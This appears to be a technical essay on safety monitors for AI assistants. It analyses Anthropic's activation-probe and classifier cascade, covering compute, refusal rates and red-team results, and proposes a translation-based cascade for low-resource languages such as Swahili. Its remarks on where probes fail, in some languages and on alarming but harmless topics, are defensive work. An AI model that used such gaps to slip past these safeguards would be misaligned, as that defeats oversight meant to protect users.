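The last system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. In the published figures, the third system used 27.8 units of computation, and the small classifier that screened all traffic accounted for 77% of that, or about 21.4 units. Replacing the small classifier with a probe, which needs almost no computation, leaves 6.4 units. The probe also passes only 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, compared with about 10% for the small classifier, which reduces the 6.4 units to 3.5. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about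 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

The probe uses activations from every layer of the assistant's model. In training, its scores are averaged over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. Training also gives the most weight to the points in a conversation where the probe's scores are highest. Otherwise the probe would learn to score the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as partly harmful.

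The probe never blocks anything on its own. When it flags an exchange, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines it, and the system combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The second check matters because in earlier tests a similar probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But in the paper's comparison, separate classifiers refused 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one, whose clear advantage is that it uses less compute.

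Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one serious weakness, but no method that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the final system is stronger than the earlier one. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, so finding only one could easily be luck.

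### What happens to other languages in a cascade?

Neither Google's paper nor Anthropic's reports results by language, and a cascade could fail badly in some languages because the second stage can catch only the requests that the first stage passes on. Aziz and colleagues found lower scores in low-resource languages, so a probe with a threshold set on English might pass on very few harmful Swahili requests.

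The remedy is to set the first threshold separately for each language. An operator could have the probe pass on the highest-scoring 10% of ordinary Swahili requests, which requires no labels. The second stage then needs to handle Swahili, and translation is one way to do that. The cascade would work as follows:

1. A small program identifies the language.
2. The probe scores the request and passes on the top 10% for that language.
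3. A translator puts those requests into English. If it refuses, the request goes to closer review.
4. An English filter classifies the translation, and the system blocks the request only if the filter flags it.

This is a proposal, not a tested system. Neither Google's cascade nor Anthropic's has a translation stage.

Suppose 50,000 requests arrive in Swahili and 50 are harmful. The probe forwards 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. The translation pipeline flags 80% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. These rates are invented, but a probe with this performance would have an AUROC of about 0.965, which is between Balani and Panda's Swahili results on the easy test (0.991) and the hard test (0.786).

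If the two stages make errors independently, the cascade catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of harmful requests and flags 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Requests translated | Harmful requests caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 45 | 4,995 |
| Translate everything | 50,000 | 40 | 999 |
| Translate everything, with a stricter threshold | 50,000 | 25 | 100 |
| Cascade, independent errors | 5,040 | 36 | 100 |
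| Cascade, same harmless requests fool both stages | 5,040 | 35 to 40 | 999 |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because an operator could also reduce false alarms by raising the English filter's threshold for flagging a request. If the filter's scores follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch 25 harmful requests, 11 fewer than the cascade catches with the same number of false alarms.

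The last row shows the result without independence. If the probe also flags every harmless request that the English filter flags, the cascade removes no false alarms. Overlap in the harmful requests that the two stages miss matters much less. The cascade catches 35 harmful requests if the stages miss none in common, and 40 if the filter misses every one that the probe misses.

### When would the errors be independent?

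Independence means that a false alarm from the probe on a harmless request doesn't make one from the filter more likely, and that a miss by the probe on a harmful request doesn't make a miss by the filter more likely. This is most plausible when the two stages fail for unrelated reasons. For example, the probe might misjudge a Swahili request because the assistant's tokenizer splits an important word badly, while a separate translator with its own tokenizer handles the word well. Or the translator might misread an idiom that the assistant understands.

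Three things would make the errors overlap. If the assistant also does the translating, a word it handles badly can cause errors in both stages. Rare slang and regional expressions may be missing from the training data of both models, even if different companies built them. Finally, some requests are hard to classify in any language. A question about how banks spot fake accounts contains the same alarming words after a perfect translation, so it could set off both a probe and a filter that was trained on similar English examples. The cascade would therefore probably remove more false alarms caused by bad translation than ones caused by the topic.

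*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports some evidence that combining approaches helps. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. But the test used no translation, and it measured agreement only on attempted attacks, whereas the proposed cascade depends mainly on agreement on harmless requests.

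An operator can check whether the two stages make independent errors by running both on the same labelled requests. Suppose that, out of 2,000 harmless Swahili requests, the probe flags 200 for the second stage and the translation pipeline, run on all 2,000, flags 40. If the errors are independent, about four requests should appear in both groups (2,000 × 0.1 × 0.02). If 30 do, the probe also flags most of the pipeline's false alarms, and the cascade will remove only 10 of the 40.

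The main reasons to build the cascade are that about 90% of Swahili speakers' requests would avoid the delay of translation, and that the probe might remove many false alarms. Saving money is a weak reason, because translating all 50,000 short requests would cost only $1.90 with GPT-5 nano, compared with $300 at Google Cloud's rate.

In languages where the probe barely works, the cascade catches fewer harmful requests than translation alone. On the hard test in Amharic, the English-trained probes did little better than chance. A probe that selects 10% of requests at random for translation sends on only 10% of the harmful ones, so the cascade would miss nine tenths of what the translation pipeline could catch. In such a language, the operator should translate every request or use a guard model that works in that language.
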